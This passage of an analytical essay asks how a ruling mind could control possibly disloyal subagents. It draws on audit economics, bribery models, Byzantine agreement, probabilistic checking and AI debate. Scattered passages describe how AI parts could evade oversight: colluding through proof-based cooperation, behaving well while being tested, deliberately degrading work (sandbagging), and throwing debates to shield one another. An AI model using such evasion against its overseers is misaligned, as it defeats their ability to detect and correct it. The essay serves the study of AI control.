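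Tivy is right that MIRI did not find a general and practical design for an agent that can trust its successors. The 2025 results still rest on strong assumptions, and a ruler may be unable to meet the conditions for proof-based cooperation. Each program needs assurance that the code it reads is the code that actually runs. Short proofs about that code must also be possible, which is a demanding requirement for a program found by machine learning. Above all, both players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a part gains exactly what its ruler loses, as in matching pennies, no proof will give it a reason to cooperate.

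Proof-based cooperation may also work against the ruler. Two disloyal parts that can read each other's source code could use the same method to prove that each will support the other in a revolt. Parts that should check each other could then secretly collude. The ruler therefore has good reason to read its parts' code while preventing them from reading one another's.

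## An inspector and officials as clever as the inspector

Human officials have no code for a ruler to read, and a ruler is seldom cleverer than all of his officials. Tax inspectors and the clerks they inspect have often gone to the same schools and passed the same examinations. Governments still collect taxes and build roads through such people, although some of the money is lost along the way. Bureaucracies are therefore a practical test of Tivy's third premise, that a ruler has to model a part to control it.

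### The inspection game

Suppose that an official can steal a sum worth 10 to him. With probability *a*, an inspector audits him, finds the theft, takes back the 10 and fines him 90. An official who steals then gains on average

10(1 − *a*) − 90*a* = 10 − 100*a*.

An honest official gains nothing, so an official does better by stealing when the audit rate *a* is below 0.1 and worse when it is above. At a rate of 0.12, a thief loses 2 on average.

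The inspector needs to know what the official stands to gain and lose by stealing, but not whether he is tempted or which month he would choose. The official's intelligence doesn't help him, since it only lets him work out that stealing does not pay. He may even know the audit rate, and the inspector has good reason to announce it. But he must not know which days the audits will fall on, so the inspector chooses them at random, as Odd does with its coin. The shopkeeper who counts her till every evening could also switch to random checks. If her cashier can take $10 and would lose $90 by being dismissed, checking one evening in eight is enough, provided that he cannot tell which.

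This saves a lot of work for a ruler with limited compute. If simulating one step takes ten, simulating 1,000 subagents that use 1,000 steps each would take 10 million steps. Simulating a random 12 per cent of them takes 1.2 million. If the penalty rises from 90 to 990, stealing stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of 1 per cent, so checking 11 subagents is enough. But a mistaken verdict then harms a loyal subagent much more.

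If the inspector does not know how much the official could gain, he has to allow for the largest plausible sum. With a possible gain of *G* and a fine of 90, stealing stops paying when *a* is above *G*/(*G* + 90).

| Possible gain from stealing | Audit rate above which stealing stops paying |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 90 | 50% |
| 810 | 90% |

Random audits are thus a cheap way of preventing petty theft and a poor way of preventing a coup.

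The inspector has interests too. Suppose that an audit costs him 1, a theft that he misses costs him 10, and the fine goes to someone else. If every official is honest, he saves money by not auditing. Officials then start to steal, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random. The inspector audits 10 per cent of the time, and officials steal 10 per cent of the time, because at that rate an audit saves him on average what it costs. Raising the fine to 190 would halve the audits but leave the thefts at 10 per cent, because the theft rate depends on the inspector's costs and not on the official's.

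In this equilibrium the inspector loses an average of 1 per official. If he could commit to auditing 11 per cent of the time, whatever he expected to find, the officials would stay honest and he would lose only 0.11 per official. A ruler made of software might make this commitment by putting the audit lottery into a program it cannot easily change.

These calculations assume that an audit always uncovers a theft. If it does so only with probability *d*, the inspector needs *ad* to be above 0.1. If an audit misses half of thefts, for example, he has to audit more than 20 per cent of the time. When *d* is below 0.1, stealing pays even if he audits everybody every time. A clever official can therefore lower *d* by hiding his thefts better. The inspector still doesn't need to predict what the official will do, but he must be able to recognise it afterwards.

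### Bribing the auditor

An inspector with many officials has to send auditors in his place, and an official can bribe an auditor. A thief who is caught stands to lose 100, the stolen 10 plus a fine of 90, so he would pay up to 100 for a clean report. If the audit rate is *a* and auditors charge a bribe of *b*, stealing brings in 10 − *ba* on average. With a bribe of 50, stealing stops being profitable at an audit rate of 20 per cent, instead of 10 per cent with honest auditors. With a bribe of 5, it is profitable at any audit rate. If auditors demand the full 100, they deter stealing as much as honest auditors would, but they keep the money.

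In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year, the economist Jean Tirole put such coalitions at the centre of a theory of organisations and argued that they can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent's output depends on his effort and his productivity. He knows his own productivity, but the principal sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the agent's productivity. He can hide proof but cannot forge it.

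A highly productive agent would like to pass for a less productive one, because he could then meet the principal's expectations with little effort. So he has a reason to bribe the supervisor to report finding nothing. Anticipating this, the principal can offer the supervisor a reward for proof of the agent's productivity. If the reward is at least as large as what the agent would lose from the report, the agent can't gain by offering a larger bribe. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts under which nobody gains from bribery.

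In the inspection game, the auditor must therefore earn at least 100 more for reporting a theft than for a clean report. The fine and the recovered money add up to exactly 100, which just covers this reward. If the penalty is prison instead of a fine, the ruler has to find 90 elsewhere. But as long as the promise of a reward works, officials do not steal, so the auditor collects few rewards.

Tirole's supervisor is also risk-averse, so he would prefer a steady salary to one that depends on what he finds. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between breaking up the coalition and insuring the supervisor. Tirole assumed that auditors cannot forge evidence. If they can, a reward of 100 would give an auditor a reason to accuse honest officials, or to demand money for not accusing them.

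An official may also pay the auditor in advance not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model and showed that the principal can sometimes ignore it, for example when supervision is likely to turn up information at low cost. The inspection game suggests that this is because an auditor who expects to find a theft and collect 100 will want almost 100 for not looking.

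The inspector can check the auditor's work instead of rewarding him. Suppose a second auditor repeats one in five of the audits that ended in a clean report. An auditor who hides a theft for a bribe of 100 then keeps the money with probability 0.8 and loses both the bribe and his job with probability 0.2. He gains nothing on average by taking the bribe if the job is worth at least 400 more to him than the next best one, since 0.8 × 100 = 0.2 × 400.

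The second auditor may take bribes too. The first auditor would lose a job worth 400 and a bribe of 100 if the second exposed him, so he would pay up to 500 for silence. By the same calculation, the second auditor's job would have to be worth 2,000. The ruler can avoid this escalation by doing the second round of checks himself. With 1,000 officials and 120 audits, he would have to repeat at most 24 of the audits.

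### Orders that pass through many hands

Large organisations can also lose control without any bribery. In a 1967 article on the size of firms, the economist Oliver Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If this fraction is 0.9 at every step down the hierarchy, workers five layers below the director carry out 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of the director's intentions. If each manager has ten subordinates, that layer contains 100,000 workers, who accomplish as much of what the director wants as 59,000 perfectly directed workers would.

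*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), quotes Williamson's reasons at length. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a message or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing. The first drawing was an owl and the last was recognisably a cat. Williamson expected the same kind of loss in a firm even if every subordinate shared the director's aims, and more of it if they did not.

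A ruler can reduce the number of layers by giving each manager more subordinates. With ten subordinates per manager, reaching 10,000 workers takes four steps, and if each step preserves 0.9 of the ruler's intentions, 0.66 remains at the end. With a hundred per manager, it takes two steps and 0.81 remains. But managers with so many subordinates have less time for each. If that lowers the fraction preserved at each step to 0.8, the total falls to 0.64, slightly less than with ten subordinates per manager.

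Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. Using a simulation in which the quality of communication changes over time, they argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. By "uncontrollable" they mean that the superior knows too little to find out what has gone wrong. They call this a conjecture and claim only to have made it plausible. The conjecture depends on their assumption that errors accumulate and nothing systematically corrects them.

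In 1978, Calvo and Wellisz argued that a hierarchy can grow without limit if employees cannot tell when their superiors are watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result because they say it needs implausible extra assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Random checks may deter an employee from neglecting his work, but they will not help him carry out an instruction that was distorted before it reached him.

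A ruler made of software can avoid much of the second problem, because it can send exact copies of an instruction to 10,000 subagents at once. The subagents' reports back to it are harder to protect. The ruler doesn't have time to read everything, so someone must summarise it, and a disloyal part can choose what to leave out.

Parallel reporting is one remedy. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to simulate dual hierarchies, along with mentoring and closer ties between superiors and subordinates, in organisations of 3 to 11 levels. If a fact has a 59 per cent chance of reaching the top of one chain of command intact, it has an 83 per cent chance of doing so through at least one of two independent chains. When the two reports disagree, the ruler also knows where to look. But a second chain doesn't help if both get their facts from the same clerk or agree on a story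 beforehand.

Another remedy is to rotate auditors before they know the people they audit well enough to collude safely. Neither side can enforce a corrupt bargain in court, so each has to trust the other, and strangers have less reason to do so. Whether rotation works depends on who chooses the next auditor.

### When audits became certain

Economists have tested these ideas on real officials. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road. The average project cost about $8,900. Government auditors normally inspected about 4 per cent of such projects. Before construction began, Olken's field staff told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. The government audit agency confirmed the audit by letter about two months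 later.

To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the real cost of each road with the cost the village reported. Some material always gets lost in construction, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7 per cent of the money for the roads was missing. Where an audit was certain, 19.2 per cent was missing. The difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but including culverts and other small works raises it to 9.1 points, which meets the standard. Overall, Olken puts the effect at about eight points, nearly a third of the loss at the usual audit rate. He also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted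 for the money, but this had little effect on average.

Even with an audit rate of 100 per cent, almost a fifth of the money disappeared. The auditors' findings agreed to some extent with those of the engineers, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the terms of the inspection game, *a* was 1, but *d* and the penalty were both low. Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share to about 6 per cent in villages whose heads faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Audited officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

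A higher audit rate can reduce waste and corruption even when it stays far below 100 per cent. In a Brazilian experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

### Auditors who told the truth

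Olken's auditors worked for the central government. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to submit yearly pollution reports from private auditors, whom they chose and paid. An audit often cost less than the required measurements would have, which suggests that many auditors did not take them. The rules already required factories to change audit firms after three years in a row, but a firm known for leniency could always find another client.

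In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The average fee on the open market was about 24,000. Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' also earned more.

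Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut such reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Factories also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which could expect the harshest penalties.

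Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a factory from adding a bribe, and checks would do little by themselves if lenient auditors still attracted more clients. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. This fits the calculation for the auditor's job, in which a good salary keeps him honest only if somebody might catch him.

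### The threat of prosecution

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 well-paid auditors spend one or two weeks in each town, and they cannot choose which projects to examine. By February 2015, they had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time, a difference determined only by the lottery.

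Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in the towns with an earlier audit. This effect is much smaller than the eight percentage points in Indonesia, because it is 8 per cent of the corruption, not of the money. But both groups of towns faced the same risk of a new audit, so the figure excludes any corruption that the lottery deterred in both groups. It measures the effect of what mayors learned from the earlier audit. News of audits also spread. Each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in towns with local media.

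An earlier audit also raised the chance of a police crackdown or conviction by 20 per cent. Avis and his co-authors estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption, and voters' reactions for a smaller share. That estimate comes from a model of how mayors decide, so it is less certain than the comparison between towns. The same model predicts that raising legal penalties by 10 per cent would reduce corruption by nearly as much.

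All three audits reduced wrongdoing without requiring anyone to predict what a particular official would do. This is good evidence against the third premise as a general rule. But substantial wrongdoing remained in each country, and none of the officials was trying to overthrow the government.

### Managers who leave no trail

An audit depends on someone being able to trace a bad result to the person responsible. The sociologist Robert Jackall described how people prevent this in *Moral Mazes* (1988), based on interviews with 143 managers at a few American companies. In his account, superiors take credit for successes and push the details, along with the blame, down to their subordinates. Ambitious managers can neglect a plant's maintenance, show good profits for a few years and move on before the machinery fails. The managers he interviewed called this outrunning one's mistakes.

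One of his examples is a coking plant, where managers put off a $6 million repair in 1975 because the chief executive wanted to save cash. They patched the ovens instead, and in 1979 the ovens collapsed, at a cost of more than $100 million including lawsuits. Nobody stole anything, and each year's decision would have looked reasonable to an auditor. Rotation makes this kind of evasion easier, because it separates managers from the results of their work.

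Jackall's evidence shows that such methods exist, but not how common they are or how much harm they do. Dozens of companies refused to let him in before a few agreed, so his sample was not random. He relied largely on what managers told him, and he had no comparison group of companies with stricter records. His findings are therefore little evidence of how well a ruler could do by recording who made each decision and paying people according to its eventual results.

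### Whether cleverer agents are worse

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued that the literature on principals and agents gives little reason to fear clever subordinates. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described a future in which AIs gradually gain influence at their human employers' expense. Economists measure such losses by *agency rents*, the amount an agent gets beyond the minimum he would accept, such as the extra 400 that keeps the auditor honest. Hanson pointed out that most models already assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents in them are modest. He added that some models have principals who are less rational than their agents, and the extra losses in those models are not huge either. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who needs advisers and for whom it is far from obvious that stupid ones would be better.

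Christiano replied that the standard models make the principal perfectly rational too. A principal less able than his agent would overlook things he could in theory have worked out, which would be like lacking information. Readers also asked Hanson which models had a weaker principal. He linked to papers, but one reader found that all of them dealt with weaker agents or with equally limited parties. A later search, which included asking several specialists in contract theory, found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. So there is little research on the situation that worries Christiano, and it supports neither side strongly.

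This objection matters less for Tivy's argument, which is about parts roughly as intelligent as their ruler. Models in which both sides reason equally well fit that case better than the case of humans employing a superintelligence. Three other objections also apply when the two sides are equally intelligent.

These models assume that a rational principal can always refuse to delegate, so the agent can never make him worse off than he would be alone. Most of them also assume that contracts are enforceable, though Hanson argued in response that parts of the literature do without this assumption. But if a subagent can ignore the ruler's penalties, most of the results no longer apply.

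The models also usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose a ruler rewards a part for lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, believing that the part can do this only by capturing the gas. If the part knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would poison everyone, the reward gives it an incentive to use that reaction. The economist Daniel Garrett, when asked about a similar case, said that such a model is easy to write down. He suggested that economists have paid it little attention because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions.

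Finally, Christiano worried about what AIs might do with ordinary rents once they had saved enough of them. He did not claim that the rents would be unusually large. The models generally end when the agent has done his job and been paid, so they cannot show whether he will use the money to raise an army. A ruler could limit this danger by rewarding its parts with something they cannot save, such as computing time that expires at the end of the day.

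### A mind that inspects its own parts

A ruler made of software can punish more quickly than a government. It can pause a disloyal part, cut its compute budget or delete it within seconds, without a trial. But a penalty deters only a part that minds it. Deletion may mean little to a part that cares about a cause and expects others to carry it on, though whether copies would share such a cause is a separate question. A penalty also can't deter a part that expects to be beyond the ruler's reach afterwards, so the ruler has to rely on barriers, like the program that blocks payments above $100, to stop an attempt to seize control of the system.

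The ruler may also know less about its parts' payoffs than a government knows about its officials'. Nearly all officials want money and want to avoid prison. A part produced by machine learning might want something that never occurred to its designer. The ruler could vary the audit rate and see when misbehaviour stops, but a part that recognised the experiment could behave well until it was over. If the ruler can only guess how much a part could gain by misbehaving, it has to set the audit rate for the largest possible gain, and that rate may be close to 100 per cent.

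An honest final auditor is easier to provide. The ruler can make the last round of checks itself, since only a small sample reaches it, and it can leave routine checks to simple programs that have no goals and so cannot be bribed. It can also keep complete records and run a part again on the same inputs, which Olken's engineers could not do with a road. For an offence like copying a forbidden file, *d* might therefore be close to 1. For a part that deliberately makes its designs slightly worse, *d* could be much lower, because the auditor would have to know how good the designs should have been.

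The ruler can at least measure how much its auditors miss. Duflo and her co-authors mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A ruler could plant 20 faults in the work it sends for audit. If the auditors report 12 of them, *d* is about 0.6, and in the original game the ruler would have to audit about 17 per cent of the time instead of 10. The estimate holds only if the auditors cannot tell a planted fault from a real one, and if disloyal parts hide their faults no better than the ruler does.

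## A computation spread over parts that may lie

Audits deter theft only if they have a good chance of finding it, and a subagent that deliberately spoils its work may be hard to catch. For many computations, though, a checker can detect a wrong answer almost every time, even if it could not have done the work itself. Computer scientists have studied such checks since the 1970s. They usually assume that a faulty part may send any message at any moment. Most of their theorems therefore hold whatever the part wants and however intelligent it is, which makes them a direct test of Tivy's third premise, that controlling a part requires modelling it.

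### Loyal generals and traitors

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine an army camped around an enemy city. A commander orders each of his lieutenants to attack or retreat. Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. The loyal ones need a procedure that guarantees two things:

1. All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they carry out the order he sent.

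The generals stand for computers. Their messages are unsigned, so a traitor can claim to have received any order, and he can tell different generals different things.

Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying and the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may be a traitor who gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, if the commander told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A disloyal commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats. Greater intelligence would not help the lieutenants, because they cannot tell from the messages who is lying.

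Four generals can cope with one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received from the commander, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the traitor is outvoted. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they report their orders truthfully, end up with the same three orders and make the same decision.

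In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals in total, so a system of 100 parts can tolerate at most 33 traitors. Six generals, for example, are too few to cope with two traitors. If some procedure did work for six, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six roles. A single traitor among the three would control only two roles, which the procedure can withstand, so three generals could cope with one traitor. This contradicts the earlier result.

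Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, a lieutenant cannot lie about the order he received. A commander who signs two different orders is caught when the lieutenants compare them, and both can then follow a rule agreed beforehand, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signed messages the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But unlike the method for unsigned messages, this one depends on limits to the traitors' abilities, because a subagent that could break the code behind the signatures could forge orders.

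Both methods assume that messages between loyal generals arrive within a known time, so that everyone can tell when a traitor has stayed silent. They also guarantee only that the loyal generals agree. If the parts vote on the result of a calculation, the loyal ones must still outnumber the traitors for the majority to be right.

If the ruler is a single trustworthy process, it can collect the answers itself and take the majority, for which 2*f* + 1 parts are enough. The bound of 3*f* + 1 applies when no part, including the one at the top, is certain to be loyal. This may be true of Tivy's ruler, since a large mind's decisions probably also come from many parts.

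### Checking a product without computing it

Voting requires several parts to do the same work. For some tasks, a ruler can check a single part's answer directly with much less computation. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for multiplying matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices in the standard way takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers.

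Let *A* be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a subagent instead returns a matrix *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The checker tosses two coins to choose a pair *r* of 0s and 1s. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final product with *C* times *r*.

| Random pair *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
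|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

The test finds the error half the time, and it rejects a wrong matrix of any size at least that often. If *C* is wrong somewhere in its second column, for example, changing only the second coin from heads to tails changes the difference between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. The difference cannot be zero in both cases, so at least one of them reveals the error.

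A correct product always passes, while a wrong one has at most a (½)²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20 independent rounds. For matrices with 10,000 rows, each round takes about 300 million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 6 billion, compared with a trillion for the standard method of multiplying the matrices. Faster methods exist, but no known one takes as few steps as a single round of the test, which takes about *n*².

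In terms of the inspection game, the checker has raised *d*, the probability that an audit finds the offence, to almost 1. The checker doesn't need to know why the subagent might cheat or where it would put the error. But the subagent must hand over *C* before the checker tosses the coins. If the subagent knew the coins would come out as (1, 0) every time, it could safely put errors in the second column.

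### Questioning a stronger prover

Freivalds' test uses a single answer from the subagent. A checker can do much more if it can ask follow-up questions. Woodcock and Andersen (2023), in *State of the Art Report*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a verifier asks a prover to carry out a computation, and the prover returns the result and then tries to convince the verifier that it is correct, sometimes over several rounds.

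In the theory of interactive proofs, the verifier has limited time but can toss coins, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which an honest prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it when the answer is no. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long that takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, a computer can work out whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length by trying every line of play and reusing the same memory for each, but this might take longer than the age of the universe.

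In 1990, Adi Shamir completed the proof that the two sets are the same, written IP = PSPACE. So a verifier that could never search the whole game can still learn who wins from an untrusted prover. Part of the method turns a question with a huge number of cases into a sum, then removes one variable at a time. For example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + *y*, and suppose the prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 6 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 5.

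1. The verifier asks for a formula for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1). The correct formula is 3*x* + 1, but its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 5. To support the false total, the prover has to send a wrong formula, such as 4*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 10. The wrong formula gives 41, so the prover must now defend the false claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 41.
3. The verifier asks for a formula for *g*(10, *y*). The correct one is 31*y*, but the prover again has to send a wrong one, such as 41*y*.
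4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7, and works out *g*(10, 7) for itself. It is 217, but the prover's formula gives 287.

Each wrong formula here describes a straight line that crosses the correct line at no more than one point. If the verifier picks from a million numbers, the prover has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection in each round. With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but a similar check would take only 100 rounds. The prover's intelligence doesn't help it, because each lie forces it to tell another, and the verifier can check the last one itself.

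The theorem establishes what the verifier can check, but it doesn't guarantee that a real prover could work out the answers. An honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computing for the hardest questions in PSPACE.

### One honest server is enough

A client with access to several provers can use a simpler method called refereed delegation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Uriel Feige and colleagues. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum later developed protocols for delegating any computation to untrusted servers, and one of these protocols is in commercial use.

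*Specular* (2022), a design for a blockchain system, describes a version with two servers. Suppose a client asks both to run the same program for a million steps. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client asks each what was in the program's memory after 500,000 steps. If the answers match, the dispute started in the second half of the run, and if they differ, it started in the first half. The client keeps halving the interval in this way, and after about 20 rounds it finds a single step where the servers agree on the memory before it but not after it. The client then runs that step itself to see which server is lying.

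In each round, the servers save time by sending only a short code computed from their memory. The client asks for the full contents only at the disputed step. As with signatures, this assumes that a server cannot break the code, which here would mean finding two different memories that produce the same code.

A client with ten servers can settle disputes between two at a time and drop the loser. An honest server never loses, so its answer survives even if the other nine lie. The client has to know that at least one server is honest, but not which one. Under the Byzantine bound, ten generals can tolerate only three traitors. The client can tolerate more liars because it is itself trustworthy and can rerun a disputed step.

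The method fails if all the servers give the same wrong answer, because there is no dispute to settle. The servers also have to do the whole computation at least twice. This still takes less computation than exact prediction by simulation, in which the ruler repeats all the work itself, using perhaps ten steps for each original one.

### Debate between two AIs

In refereed delegation, the client can run any single step of the program, but many questions, such as whether a research project was sound, have no program to run. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs could debate such questions in front of a human judge. One AI defends an answer and the other attacks it, and they narrow the argument until the judge can settle the last point without help.

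*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function in it returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a single step that relies on an outside library, and they end up arguing about which version is installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

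In complexity theory, debate can also settle every question in PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose one debater claims that the first player in a board game can force a win. The debaters play the game, and the judge looks at the final position. The debater who is right can win because they have a winning reply to every move.

The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cross-examination. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a calculation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. For a calculation of about a million simple operations, the judge needs only 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of Bob's objection and three give the disputed result and its two inputs.

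Real debaters have limited computing power, and Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into ten, and so on. If Bob has to guess every time, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

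Brown-Cohen and colleagues tackle this problem with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice still divides the claim, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Her reward is larger the further his estimates are from the truth, or from his own later estimates, provided that she names the direction of the error correctly. In the example, Bob can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, while saying that one of the ten certainly contains one. Alice does not know which range it is either, so she can gain very little from his uncertainty.

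They prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can keep her average gain small with only moderately more computing power than she has. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument whose every part she can answer correctly and whose conclusion is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the parts are unlikely to overturn it. A long mathematical proof divided into its lines is not stable, because one wrong line makes it fail, so the protocol would reject the proof even if it were correct.

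The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each step, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, but not necessarily for each one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a guarantee for each individual question, for arguments that are stable in the same sense. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because 40 out of 60 studies support it, and both sides accept that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, at most 30 studies support the drug, so at least ten of her 40 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of getting a false one. If Alice had claimed a bare majority of 31, a single false claim could have misled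 the judge. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses the debate.

If each study needs an argument of the same kind, and so does each claim in that argument, one debate has at least a (¼)³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false conclusion. About 300 debates would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean checking 60³, or 216,000, claims.

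Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge is a black box that only answers questions. The method behind IP = PSPACE avoids this limit because the verifier has a formula for the question and can evaluate it at any point, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but an AI still has to learn them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that do not know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts. In ordinary learning of this kind, a few wrong labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes, but in debate, wrong verdicts can cause many times more. On some problems, a learner that would make only ten mistakes with a perfect judge could make on the order of 1,000 if 100 verdicts were wrong.

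Debate would suit a ruler that has to judge work beyond its own understanding. But the theory assumes that one debater gains what the other loses, and two disloyal parts might deliberately lose a few debates to protect each other.

### What the checker has to know

All of these methods need a clear task. Freivalds' test can show that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, but not that these were the right matrices to multiply. It also cannot show whether the subagent copied a secret file while multiplying them. To prevent that, the ruler needs barriers, like the small program that blocks large payments.

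Methods that rely on several parts also need a limit on how many are disloyal. A system of 100 parts designed to withstand 33 traitors is not guaranteed to work if there are 34. The designer cannot directly observe how many traitors there are and has to estimate the number, and that estimate depends on whether parts tend to fail separately or together.

Suppose three programs vote on an answer, and each is wrong once in a thousand runs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a million runs. But if a tenth of each program's errors come from a cause that makes all three fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure, the majority will be wrong about once in 10,000 runs, over thirty times as often.

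### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Engineers had already begun to rely on the assumption that they do. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately developed programs to control its wing flaps and compared their results.

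Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a very thoroughly tested program.

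Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many inputs as would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

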